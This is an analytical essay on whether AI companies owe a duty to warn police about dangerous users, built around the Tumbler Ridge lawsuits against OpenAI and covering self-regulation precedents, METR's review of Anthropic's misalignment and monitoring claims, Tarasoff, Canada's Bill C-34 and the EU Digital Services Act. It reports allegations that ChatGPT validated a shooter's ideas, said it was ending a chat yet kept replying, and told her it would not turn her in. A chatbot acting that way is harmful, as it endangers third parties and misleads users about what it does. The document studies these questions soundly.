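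Rees titled his book *Hostages of Each Other* because every nuclear operator knew that another bad accident at anyone's plant could end the industry. Chemical companies had a weaker version of the same problem. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical firm harmed other firms more after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. With less to fear from each other's accidents, firms may have had less reason to press a careless member to improve. King and Lenox note that a trade association can protect its members' shared reputation by changing public opinion without reducing pollution.

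Researchers cannot compare the nuclear institute's members with non-members, as they could for chemicals, because every American operator joined. The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. The institute may deserve much of the credit for safer plants, but no study can measure how much. It keeps its grades from the public, which probably makes operators more candid with inspectors. An AI body modeled on it would not satisfy people who object to secret referral thresholds.

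### Boeing and delegated certification

In aviation, a public body writes the rules, but manufacturers do some of the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated part of its certification work because it does not have enough engineers to examine every component. Since 2009, Boeing has managed a unit of its own employees who approve designs on the FAA's behalf.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false data from a single sensor. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about how MCAS worked. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the agency.

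A committee of the US House of Representatives went further in September 2020, concluding that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA. This included a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the fault and found the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39 percent of the representatives who replied perceived undue pressure.

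Although some inquiries condemned delegation, a committee appointed by the transportation secretary judged in January 2020 that the FAA's system of delegation was sound. Congress kept the system, but that December it passed a law giving the FAA more control over which employees could act for the agency.

The FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft, but it could make little use of that power while the most important facts stayed inside Boeing. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's managers stopped a warning in much the same way, which OpenAI denies. Boeing's engineers had a formal duty to the regulator, but OpenAI's investigators answer only to the company. The crashes also show that putting a public body in charge is not enough if it relies on the company to tell it what to look at.

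### Promises to the White House

The closest comparison is AI companies' other promises. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. The White House set no penalties and created no way to monitor compliance.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For each company and indicator, two researchers separately looked for public evidence from before 2025 that the company had kept its promise. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

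The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73, while Apple came last with 13. Companies scored lowest on the commitment to secure model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Eleven companies scored zero on it.

One indicator directly relevant to the Tumbler Ridge dispute measured whether companies had kept their promise to empower their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with dangerous uses of a product. To get the point, a company had to identify such a team publicly and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller AI company, did so. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators but missed this one, about six months before its staff debated whether to report the shooter's account.

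A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published, and some have good reasons to keep security measures secret. A full score could also overstate what a company did. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, since companies might have done the same things without them. The researchers recommend that, six months after making a commitment, companies publish a report on what they did to meet it.

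A weaker study, Aaronson and Moreno's *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* (2025), suggests the same. They searched the websites of Google, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found that none identified who on its staff, management or board was accountable for responsible AI. Much of the rest of the study relies on counting keywords and asking chatbots about their own training, which reveals little about how a company behaves.

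### Letting METR look inside

Some companies now let outsiders see more than their public documents. On October 20, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The section concerned misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or cut any part of the review, but it cut nothing.

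The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but they attributed this mainly to its models not yet being capable enough to cause one, and much less to its safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed, which readers of that version could not have discovered.

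By then Anthropic had agreed to broader terms. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the review, announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. It also mentioned a White House accord in which companies had pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

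A company that allows an outside assessment can still remove evidence from the published report. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

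In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers "No". Gyges cites METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The new terms, announced a month later, do not remove either objection. But social ties have not stopped METR from criticizing Anthropic in public, and an inspector without power can still be useful if someone who can act on the findings reads them.

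These reviews are about what AI models might do, not how Anthropic treats users who threaten people, but they show that a company can open confidential files to outsiders when it wants to.

### Which conditions hold for threat referral?

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, one of the researchers who studied Responsible Care, says successful programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. They also evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, often bring in third parties to check it, and give members a forum for changing the rules. In the nuclear case, members also share an interest in preventing any member's failure. The table compares the cases on the conditions that matter most here.

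| Case | Could outsiders measure results? | Did well-informed outsiders inspect? | Was there a serious penalty? | Did one company's failure threaten the others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Yes, through a federal register | No | No | Yes, through reputation |
| Nuclear operators' institute | Partly; its grades are secret | Yes, including staff from other operators | Yes, through the regulator | Yes, strongly |
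| Boeing 737 MAX | Partly; Boeing withheld test results | No; the FAA lacked key facts | Yes | Not the main safeguard |
| White House AI commitments | Only from company documents | Not as part of the scheme | No | Somewhat |
| Threat referral | Barely; one company has published one count | No sign of it | None for breaking a company's own rule | Somewhat |

Threat referral is hard to measure, so copying the chemical industry would not be easy. Researchers could expose the failings of Responsible Care because Congress had already made plants report their emissions. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Emissions figures are also easy to interpret, because lower is always better. A higher number of referrals could be better or worse, so an inspector would have to read a sample of individual cases.

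Companies could arrange that kind of inspection if they chose to. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic admitted evaluators. But the evidence on referrals consists of people's private conversations. A company that wanted to hide an embarrassing file could cite its users' privacy, which is a more convincing reason than trade secrets and often a sincere one. Removing names would help, though a long conversation about someone's job, family and town can still identify them.

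The missing penalty is easier to supply. Canada's threat to legislate after Tumbler Ridge worked a little like the nuclear commission, the regulator behind the nuclear institute. But the commission has its own inspectors to check whether a plant has improved, while Canada had to rely largely on OpenAI's word.

AI companies have a stronger shared interest in preventing missed threats than in preventing mistaken reports. A massacre linked to ChatGPT makes strict laws more likely for Claude and Gemini too, so Anthropic and Google have some reason to want OpenAI to do better. But they also compete with OpenAI for customers in a way that nuclear operators did not, and might gain users if its reputation suffered. A police raid on an innocent user is much less likely to worry the whole industry. An organization founded by the companies to protect their common reputation would therefore probably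 encourage more referrals, whether or not more were needed.

The hazard is also different. A nuclear operator can shut down its reactor, but a chatbot company controls only a user's account, and a banned user can run a freely available model on a computer that no company monitors.

The easiest part of the nuclear model to copy would be the exchange of lessons. Operators study one another's near misses because a mistake at one plant could soon happen at another. Chatbot companies could do the same with anonymized accounts of threats they missed and people they reported needlessly. One possible venue is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members at the end of 2024 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. But while the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits are pending, OpenAI's lawyers may not want the company to describe its mistakes to competitors.

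## Can courts impose a duty to warn?

The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits could limit OpenAI's discretion over referrals even if no legislature acts. The plaintiffs want a federal court in California to hold that the company had a duty to warn. In civil law, this is a duty to take reasonable steps to protect someone from a danger posed by a third person. OpenAI would still write its own referral rule, but it could owe damages if a jury found the rule, or the way staff applied it, unreasonable. Sharma notes that no court has applied such a duty to an AI company.

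The plaintiffs start at a disadvantage under the common law, the rules that judges develop through their decisions. People must take care not to injure others, but they usually have no duty to control someone else or to warn of what that person might do. If a stranger in a bar threatens to shoot his boss, a customer who overhears him has no legal duty to warn anyone. The main exception is for someone who has a special relationship with the dangerous person or the potential victim. A hospital, for example, must take reasonable care to stop a patient from hurting other people.

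### The Tarasoff case

The plaintiffs rely on the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but Moore could easily have worked out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore and two colleagues decided that Poddar belonged in a mental hospital, and Moore wrote to the campus police asking for help. Officers detained Poddar, thought he was rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return the letter and ordered staff to destroy the copies and Moore's notes and not to have Poddar committed. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her that October.

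That is her parents' account. The court had to decide only whether they could have a case if it was true, and it held that they could. A therapist who determines, or by the standards of the profession should determine, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This might require warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. Moore had told the police, but the parents could still argue that he and his colleagues should have warned Tarasoff or someone likely to tell her.

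The American Psychiatric Association and other groups objected that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The court answered that therapists need only show the ordinary skill of their profession, and that a judgment that looks wrong in hindsight does not by itself prove negligence. It called the risk of unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save. Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because these therapists had allegedly predicted the killing, and he would not have made therapists liable for failing to predict violence.

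In 1985 California's legislature narrowed the rule in roughly the direction Mosk wanted. Under the current text, section 43.92 in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a psychotherapist can be liable only if the patient communicated "a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim". The therapist satisfies the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. A therapist who never hears a threat has no duty to the victim under this section, even if they miss every sign of danger.

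*Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit it, and four that recognize neither rule.

### What the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs must prove

Victims and their families filed the first seven suits in April 2026, including the mother of a girl who died and a 12-year-old whom the shooter wounded. Teachers, students and a principal who were at the school filed the thirty September complaints, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the September suits on OpenAI's walking away from mediation, The Canadian Press reported in *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

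The province and the school board sued on September 21 to recover public money. Their complaint lists the costs of policing, health care, support for victims, and demolishing and replacing the school, but gives no total. When British Columbia sued tobacco and opioid companies, it relied on statutes written for those cases. Sharma points out that the province has no such statute here and relies on California common law, starting with *Tarasoff*.

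The table covers the five of the province's claims that bear most on how a company handles a dangerous user.

| Claim | What the plaintiffs allege | What they must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to warn the police | Reviewers found a credible risk and recommended a referral, but leaders refused | OpenAI owed a duty to warn and breached it, and the breach contributed to the harm | No court has extended the duty to an AI company |
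| Negligent undertaking | OpenAI told the public it would detect and refer threats, then did so carelessly | OpenAI took on a protective task, and its carelessness increased the danger or let down people who relied on it | Showing that the police or public relied on OpenAI |
| Negligent entrustment | OpenAI supplied ChatGPT again to a user it had banned for violent misuse | OpenAI gave a dangerous thing to someone it knew, or should have known, would misuse it | A chatbot may not count as such a thing |
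| Design defect | ChatGPT kept the user engaged and validated her ideas without refusing reliably | A safer design was feasible, and the chosen design contributed to the attack | Linking the design to what she did |
| Aiding and abetting | OpenAI kept supplying ChatGPT although it knew of her plans | OpenAI had actual knowledge and gave substantial assistance | Proving knowledge and intent |

Causation is a problem for all five claims. Even a plaintiff suing a psychotherapist must show that the failure to protect was a "substantial factor" in the harm, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 503A. Psychotherapist’s Duty to Protect Intended Victim From Patient’s Threat* (2025), a model jury instruction. Civil plaintiffs generally have to show that their version of events is more likely true than not. If a referral in June 2025 would have had a one-in-four chance of preventing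 the attack, as in the invented example earlier, the plaintiffs could prove that OpenAI had a duty and acted carelessly, and still lose. They need evidence of what the Canadian police would have done with a report.

The claim about warning the police challenges company discretion most directly, but negligent undertaking may be easier to establish because the plaintiffs wouldn't have to show that OpenAI resembles a therapist. A company that volunteers to protect people can be liable for doing it badly. OpenAI published its best-known description of how it refers threats in August 2025, two months after it banned the account. This weakens the undertaking claim, since nobody could have relied on that description in June. The description helps the plaintiffs more with the months after its publication, when the shooter was using her second account.

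A victory on this claim could also discourage companies from disclosing their practices. OpenAI has published more about its referrals than its competitors have, and a court that held it to those statements would give xAI and Google a reason to keep publishing very little.

Negligent entrustment usually involves something like lending a car to a friend who is drunk. OpenAI cut off the shooter once, and it can argue that it didn't know she had come back. The plaintiffs would have to show that a reasonable company would have recognized her. Aiding and abetting is even harder to prove, because it requires showing that the company knew what the user was planning, not just that it should have known. Sharma notes that the province pleads OpenAI's knowledge and intent "on information and belief", which means it believes the allegation but does not yet claim direct proof.

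The design claim has had the most encouragement from another court. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) describes a May 2025 ruling in a suit against Character Technologies, the maker of a chatbot app, over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let the boy's mother pursue claims that the app was a defective product and that the company had been negligent. The judge did not decide whether the claims were true.

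The case concerned a user's own death, so it did not raise the question of when a company must protect strangers from a user. A verdict that ChatGPT was defective might prompt OpenAI to change how the chatbot answers violent questions, but the jury would not have to consider when the company should call the police.

### OpenAI's defence

On September 2, OpenAI asked the California court to send the cases to British Columbia, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). The company said that the police officers, mental health providers and school officials whose evidence matters are there, and that the court cannot compel them to testify.

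That is a reasonable point about causation, since those witnesses know most about whether a warning would have helped. But the claims also depend on what OpenAI's staff knew and decided, and the province whose courts OpenAI recommends has chosen to sue in California. If OpenAI wins the argument over where the case should be heard, the judge may never decide whether the company had a duty to warn.

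OpenAI also argues, in its motion to dismiss, that it had no legal duty to tell the police about the shooter's conversations. It rejects the comparison with a psychotherapist whose patient makes a serious threat against "a readily identifiable person", as Bot Mutiny reports. A largely unredacted version of the motion became public on December 7, 2026. OpenAI had filed it weeks earlier, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), though EconoTimes dates the filing to December 6. In a suit over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI also says that it had no duty to warn, according to Law360.

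Sam Altman's apology to Tumbler Ridge does not contradict this defence, because a company can regret not calling the police and still argue that the law let it decide whether to call.

### How much is OpenAI like a therapist?

Therapists accept particular people as patients and treat them, often for months, whereas OpenAI opens accounts for hundreds of millions of people it never meets. The shooter confided in ChatGPT over many months, and OpenAI's employees read some of what she wrote, so they may have learned things that a therapist would have. But under *Tarasoff*, knowing of a danger is not enough to create a duty to warn, which helps OpenAI a great deal. The campus police had detained Poddar and knew that his psychologist wanted him committed. The Supreme Court of California nevertheless held that they had no special relationship with either him or Tarasoff, and therefore no duty to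 warn her.

The plaintiffs can answer that the police gave Poddar nothing. OpenAI provided the service she allegedly used to plan violence, collected her messages, and set up a team to look for dangerous users. A court could treat that as a new kind of special relationship. The court in *Tarasoff* wrote that legal duties are not "discoverable facts of nature" but conclusions about when people should be liable, which leaves judges some room to extend them. A judge who extended them to OpenAI would have to explain why the same reasoning does not cover every email provider and social network that scans for threats.

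A second difference is that a jury can judge a therapist by what other competent therapists would have done, but people who review chatbot conversations don't belong to a profession with settled standards. Lior asks how they can be expected to anticipate violence when trained therapists struggle to. That is a strong objection to making companies liable for dangers they *should* have recognized, but a much weaker one if the company's own investigators did recognize the danger, as the plaintiffs allege and OpenAI denies. Even Mosk, who distrusted psychiatric predictions, accepted liability when a therapist had actually predicted violence.

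*Tarasoff* also counters the argument that managers can cancel their investigators' conclusion by disagreeing with it. Powelson overruled Moore, yet the court let the parents proceed against both men for failing to warn. Powelson was immune only for deciding not to confine Poddar, under a California statute that protects public employees and would not cover a private company. If the plaintiffs can prove that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat, a manager's veto may be a weak defence. But if the duty depended entirely on investigators' conclusions, a company would have a reason to discourage them from writing any down.

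The lack of an identifiable victim may be the plaintiffs' biggest problem. Poddar had described one woman. The shooter named places in Alberta, but OpenAI says that her messages did not mention the school or any plaintiff. A therapist who had heard the same things could argue under section 43.92 that the children at the school were not reasonably identifiable. By contrast, if the man who lost his job at the Ohio warehouse had told a therapist that he was going to shoot the supervisor there, the supervisor would probably count as reasonably identifiable.

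That section covers only psychotherapists, so OpenAI cannot directly claim its protection. In theory, a court could apply the broader wording of *Tarasoff*, "foreseeable victim", and ask whether OpenAI should have foreseen an attack on some group of people near her. But it would be strange to impose a wider duty on a software company than on the psychotherapists for whom courts created the duty. The plaintiffs' best reply is that their main complaint is OpenAI's failure to tell the police, who can visit a dangerous person without knowing whom she will attack.

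Therapists and OpenAI also differ in their power to control a dangerous person. Therapists can change a patient's treatment or ask for the patient to be committed. OpenAI can close an account, but a banned user may return under another name or use a rival's chatbot. This difference matters less than it first appears, because the therapists in *Tarasoff* could have met their duty with a warning. OpenAI can also give a warning if it can find out who the user is and where she lives. It also controls how its product responds to her, which is a form of control therapists lack.

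The case for a duty to warn is stronger against an AI company than against a therapist only in regard to confidentiality. Therapists must promise secrecy to do their job, and the court in *Tarasoff* had to weigh that promise against the victim's life. Lior points out that AI companies owe users much weaker confidentiality, so a duty to disclose would conflict less with their other obligations. But users may expect more privacy than the law gives them, particularly when a chatbot tells them it won't turn them in, as ChatGPT told the shooter.

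OpenAI has the stronger argument if the court asks whether the company is effectively a therapist, but the plaintiffs do better if the court asks the narrower question of what a company must do after its own investigators have read a user's messages and concluded that the user is dangerous.

### A duty limited to what staff have reviewed

Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, proposes a similarly limited duty to warn in *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* (2026). It would apply only when an AI system has flagged a user's behaviour and people have reviewed it, and it could begin with the most serious and credible threats. Courts would have to decide how specific a threat must be and whom the company should tell.

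The proposal avoids the worst problem with a broad duty, that companies would have to search every conversation for signs of danger. It would apply to the Tumbler Ridge account, which OpenAI's software flagged and its staff reviewed, but not to the Florida State University suspect's account if OpenAI's systems detected nothing before the attack, however alarming the messages look now.

The same limit creates a loophole. A company could have software ban violent users automatically, without showing their messages to anyone, and so never acquire a duty to warn. Lior recognizes that companies might monitor less to avoid learning about threats, but expects courts to reject "willful blindness". To do that, a court would have to hold a company liable for some things it had chosen not to review, which would make the duty somewhat broader.

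Lior discusses a lawsuit in which a father alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks before the son killed himself, and that Google never restricted it. Lior considers the case promising for a duty to protect, but the narrow duty would not have applied if no person at Google read the flagged conversations. Repeated serious flags could also trigger the duty, but that would cause more false alarms.

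### What the courts have decided so far

As of December 8, 2026, the court had not ruled on OpenAI's liability. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley's December 3 order concerned public access to court papers, but it also bears on referrals. OpenAI had cited the Stored Communications Act, the American privacy statute with the emergency exception, as a reason to keep the chats sealed. Bot Mutiny reports that Corley found OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT, or that the company could not consent to disclosure. That is not a ruling that the act doesn't apply, but it gives companies less reason to assume that it does.

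A ruling in another case against OpenAI was also procedural. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. On April 13, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg ruled that the family's second suit, in state court, was not reason enough to dismiss the federal one, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He did not decide whether OpenAI had a duty to the mother.

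If Corley lets the Tumbler Ridge claim about warning the police continue after the February 2027 hearing, she will have accepted that a duty to warn could exist on the facts alleged. The plaintiffs would still have to prove those facts.

### Could lawsuits take the place of regulation?

Unlike most regulation, lawsuits can compensate victims. A fine for failing to report a threat would normally go to the government, while damages could pay for a wounded child's care. British Columbia's suit extends this idea to taxpayers, who are paying for the new school.

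Lawsuits also force companies to disclose information. The public can read parts of the shooter's conversations only because plaintiffs quoted them in court. If the cases continue, the plaintiffs can demand internal messages about the June 2025 decision and question under oath the people who made it. A transparency duty that required only a yearly count of referrals would reveal less about a single case.

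But a settlement can end a lawsuit at any point. Rinkerman notes that the parties to another suit against Character Technologies, over a girl's death in Colorado, told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed in principle to settle. Settlements can give grieving families money without years of litigation. They also leave other companies without a ruling to follow, and the documents may stay private.

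Courts are slow as well. Poddar killed Tarasoff in 1969, the court announced its rule in 1976, and California's legislature didn't give therapists a clear way to satisfy it until 1985. AI companies may replace their detection systems several times before an appeal over one of them ends. Liability also comes only after someone has been hurt. Fear of being sued can prevent later attacks, but only if companies know what they should do differently. Under a standard of "reasonable care," a reviewer can't tell whether to refer a case when the chance of an attack is 1 percent or only when it is 10 percent.

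A company that is unsure when it has a duty to warn will probably report more people to be safe. Giving companies the protection that section 43.92 gives therapists would make the rule clearer, but it could also increase over-reporting. Therapists meet their duty by telling the victim and the police. If a company could protect itself by sending a similar report, its lawyers would have little reason to advise against it, even when reviewers thought the user was harmless.

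The differences among states add to this pressure. A therapist can learn one state's law, but OpenAI's reviewers handle users in every state. The simplest policy for a national company would be to follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, so a California jury could influence when the police visit someone in Ohio or British Columbia. People who object to a private company making that decision may also object to a California jury making it.

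## What do laws and bills require AI companies to report?

Legislatures can create a duty to report threats without waiting for the courts. Four months after the Tumbler Ridge attack, Canada's government introduced a bill that would require chatbot companies to disclose any rules they have for contacting the police, but would not require them to adopt such rules. The European Union already requires some online services to report threats to life, though it is unclear whether this covers private conversations with ChatGPT. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material but does not require them to report a planned shooting.

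### What Bill C-34 would make chatbots do

Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate large social media and chatbot services. The federal cabinet would set the number of users at which a chatbot counts as large, and could add smaller chatbots that pose a significant risk. The bill covers chatbots that people can use for something like a lasting human relationship, including friendship or therapeutic support, even if the company doesn't sell them for that purpose. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would therefore probably all qualify.

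Section 51 applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm, or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service. The service must suit the situation, be available at that moment, and let the user talk with a person.

If the man who lost his warehouse job lived in Ontario and wrote that he was going to shoot his old supervisor, the chatbot would have to stop the conversation and direct him to someone he could talk to. The company would not have to tell the supervisor or the police. If he wrote only that he had bought a rifle and asked when the morning shift arrived, section 51 might not apply, because he would not have expressed an intention.

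The section might have improved ChatGPT's conversation with the Tumbler Ridge shooter about West Edmonton Mall, in which ChatGPT wrote that it was ending the chat and then produced 67 more replies. But the bill requires only an interruption, so a chatbot could point the user to the crisis service and then continue if the user typed again. Section 53 would separately require the company to reduce the risk that its chatbot encourages violence.

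Section 52 lets the Commission add measures by regulation for the same situations. In theory, these could include reports to the police, but the rest of the bill suggests that its drafters did not intend this. The bill deals with police reports in other sections and requires a later review of whether to make them compulsory, which would make little sense if the Commission could already do so. It also requires the Commission to consult the Privacy Commissioner before issuing advice on police reports, but not before making regulations under section 52. A company would therefore have good grounds to challenge a section 52 regulation that compelled police reports.

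Section 12 would not require companies to search their services for harmful content. But a chatbot can interrupt someone who announces a killing only if software recognizes the announcement, so companies would need some automated detection, though not human review.

### A referral rule, "if any"

Each company would have to give the Commission a digital safety plan. The plan must describe the criteria and processes, "if any", that the company uses to decide whether to notify the police about someone who may kill or seriously injure another person (section 58(1)(f)). It must also give the number of notifications, name each police agency that received one and describe the circumstances (section 58(1)(g)).

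Because of the words "if any", a company with no criteria could comply by saying it has none. The bill therefore requires transparency about referrals but does not require companies to make them.

The public would learn more than it does now from OpenAI's single quarterly total, but less than the Commission would. Section 58(5) bars companies from publishing the circumstances of a notification, or any other detail about one that could prejudice a criminal investigation. Section 58(6) lets them leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial or technical information. OpenAI could argue that this exception covers its investigators' unpublished criteria.

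The plans would also omit the number of cases that staff read and closed without reporting them to the police, unless the Commission added this by regulation. These are the decisions that most concern critics. The plans would give the number of reports to the police, but if OpenAI had filed a plan for 2025, that total would not have included the Tumbler Ridge account.

Section 17 would, however, require the Commission to issue guidelines on when a company "should" notify the RCMP, what information to send and how. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone killing or seriously injuring another person. That is a low starting point, since it requires neither an imminent attack nor an identifiable target. The Commission could recommend a narrower threshold after consulting the RCMP and the Privacy Commissioner, and it would have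 to consider freedom of expression and privacy.

A company could ignore the guidelines without breaking the law, but they may still affect how companies behave. The Commission could compare the criteria in a company's plan with the guidelines, and a future victim's lawyers might cite them as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

### Penalties, objections and the bill's progress

The Commission could fine a company up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, for breaking the act or its regulations. Each day that a violation continued would count as a separate violation. A company could avoid liability by proving that it had taken due care. Defying an order or misleading the Commission would be an offence, with a maximum fine of 20 million dollars or 5 percent of revenue.

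A company with yearly revenue of $40 billion could therefore face a penalty of $1.2 billion for refusing to file its plan. If it filed a truthful plan but then told nobody about a user who had threatened to kill someone, the bill would impose no penalty.

The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill the day after the government introduced it, but complained that it did not require AI companies to report violent content to the police, a requirement the province had requested after Tumbler Ridge. Sharma said that the minister responsible, Marc Miller, had told her the government wanted guidelines on platforms' responsibility to report certain content. Section 17 provides the guidelines, but the regulator cannot enforce them.

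By September, Sharma had also asked Ottawa to amend the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026). Days later, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that fall. The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026) says it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or something new.

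The government has not ruled out mandatory reporting. Section 128 requires the minister to have the act reviewed within three years of that section taking effect. The review's report must recommend whether to make companies notify the police, and the minister has up to a year after the review to present it to Parliament. A legal duty might therefore come four or more years after the bill passes. In The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026), Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step whose effect depends on the details.

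On December 5, 2026, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The governing Liberals have a majority, so Miller can largely decide which amendments pass. He is considering one that would extend the bill to video game platforms, according to Collins's *Miller considering amending C-34 to include video game platforms* (2026). Most of the argument has been about banning social media accounts for children under 16 and how to define hateful content, not about calling the police.

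The guidelines would take longer still. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) quotes Conservative MP Jacob Mantle, who cited government estimates that the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to get started and issue rules or guidance. The cabinet would also choose when each part of the act took effect. If the bill became law in the spring of 2027, companies might wait until well into 2028 for official advice on when to call the RCMP.

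### The European duty to report threats to life

The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. Under Article 18, a provider of hosting services that becomes aware of information "giving rise to a suspicion" of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the EU country concerned. It must also give them all the relevant information it has. The duty applies whether the crime has already happened, is under way or is likely to happen. If the provider can't identify the country with reasonable certainty, it must inform the police in the country where it is based, or Europol, the EU's police agency, or both.

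OpenAI's rule requires a risk to be credible and imminent, whereas Article 18 requires only a suspicion that a crime is likely. A user who plans to attack a school months from now could therefore meet the test in Article 18 but not OpenAI's. Article 18 covers hosting services of any size, according to *Notification obligation pursuant to Article 18 of the Digital Services Act*, a guide from Germany's federal police (BKA), although Van Dort describes it as a duty of large platforms.

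Article 18 covers ChatGPT only if it is a hosting service, which the act defines as a service that stores information users provide, at their request. ChatGPT seems to fit because it saves conversations so that users can return to them. OpenAI could reply that people come to ChatGPT for answers and that storing their messages is incidental, as it might be for a translation program that keeps a history. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is a hybrid of a search engine and a platform, and that both are types of hosting service, so Article 18 would apply.

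The European Commission announced on August 31, 2026, that ChatGPT was a "Very Large Online Search Engine" under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). This category carries some of the act's strictest duties. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, the duties include assessing risks, reducing them and undergoing independent audits, and they apply to ChatGPT's search function. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, reports that OpenAI had until the end of November to comply.

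The designation doesn't decide whether Article 18 covers a private conversation. Suppose the man with the rifle lived in Dortmund. He would be using the search engine if he asked ChatGPT to search the web for his old supervisor's address, but he might not be if he only described his plan. Even for the search, Article 18 would apply only if a court accepted that a search engine is a hosting service.

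OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a help page for European users, offers a form for reporting illegal content "pursuant to Article 16". A guide to the act by the Portuguese law firm VdA groups Articles 16 to 18 together as duties of hosting providers. Offering the form could therefore make it harder for OpenAI to argue that Article 18 does not apply to it, although the company might be offering it only for content that users share publicly, or out of caution. The help page does not mention Article 18, and it gives user numbers only for ChatGPT search, which had an average of about 185.6 million monthly users in the six months to September 30, 2026.

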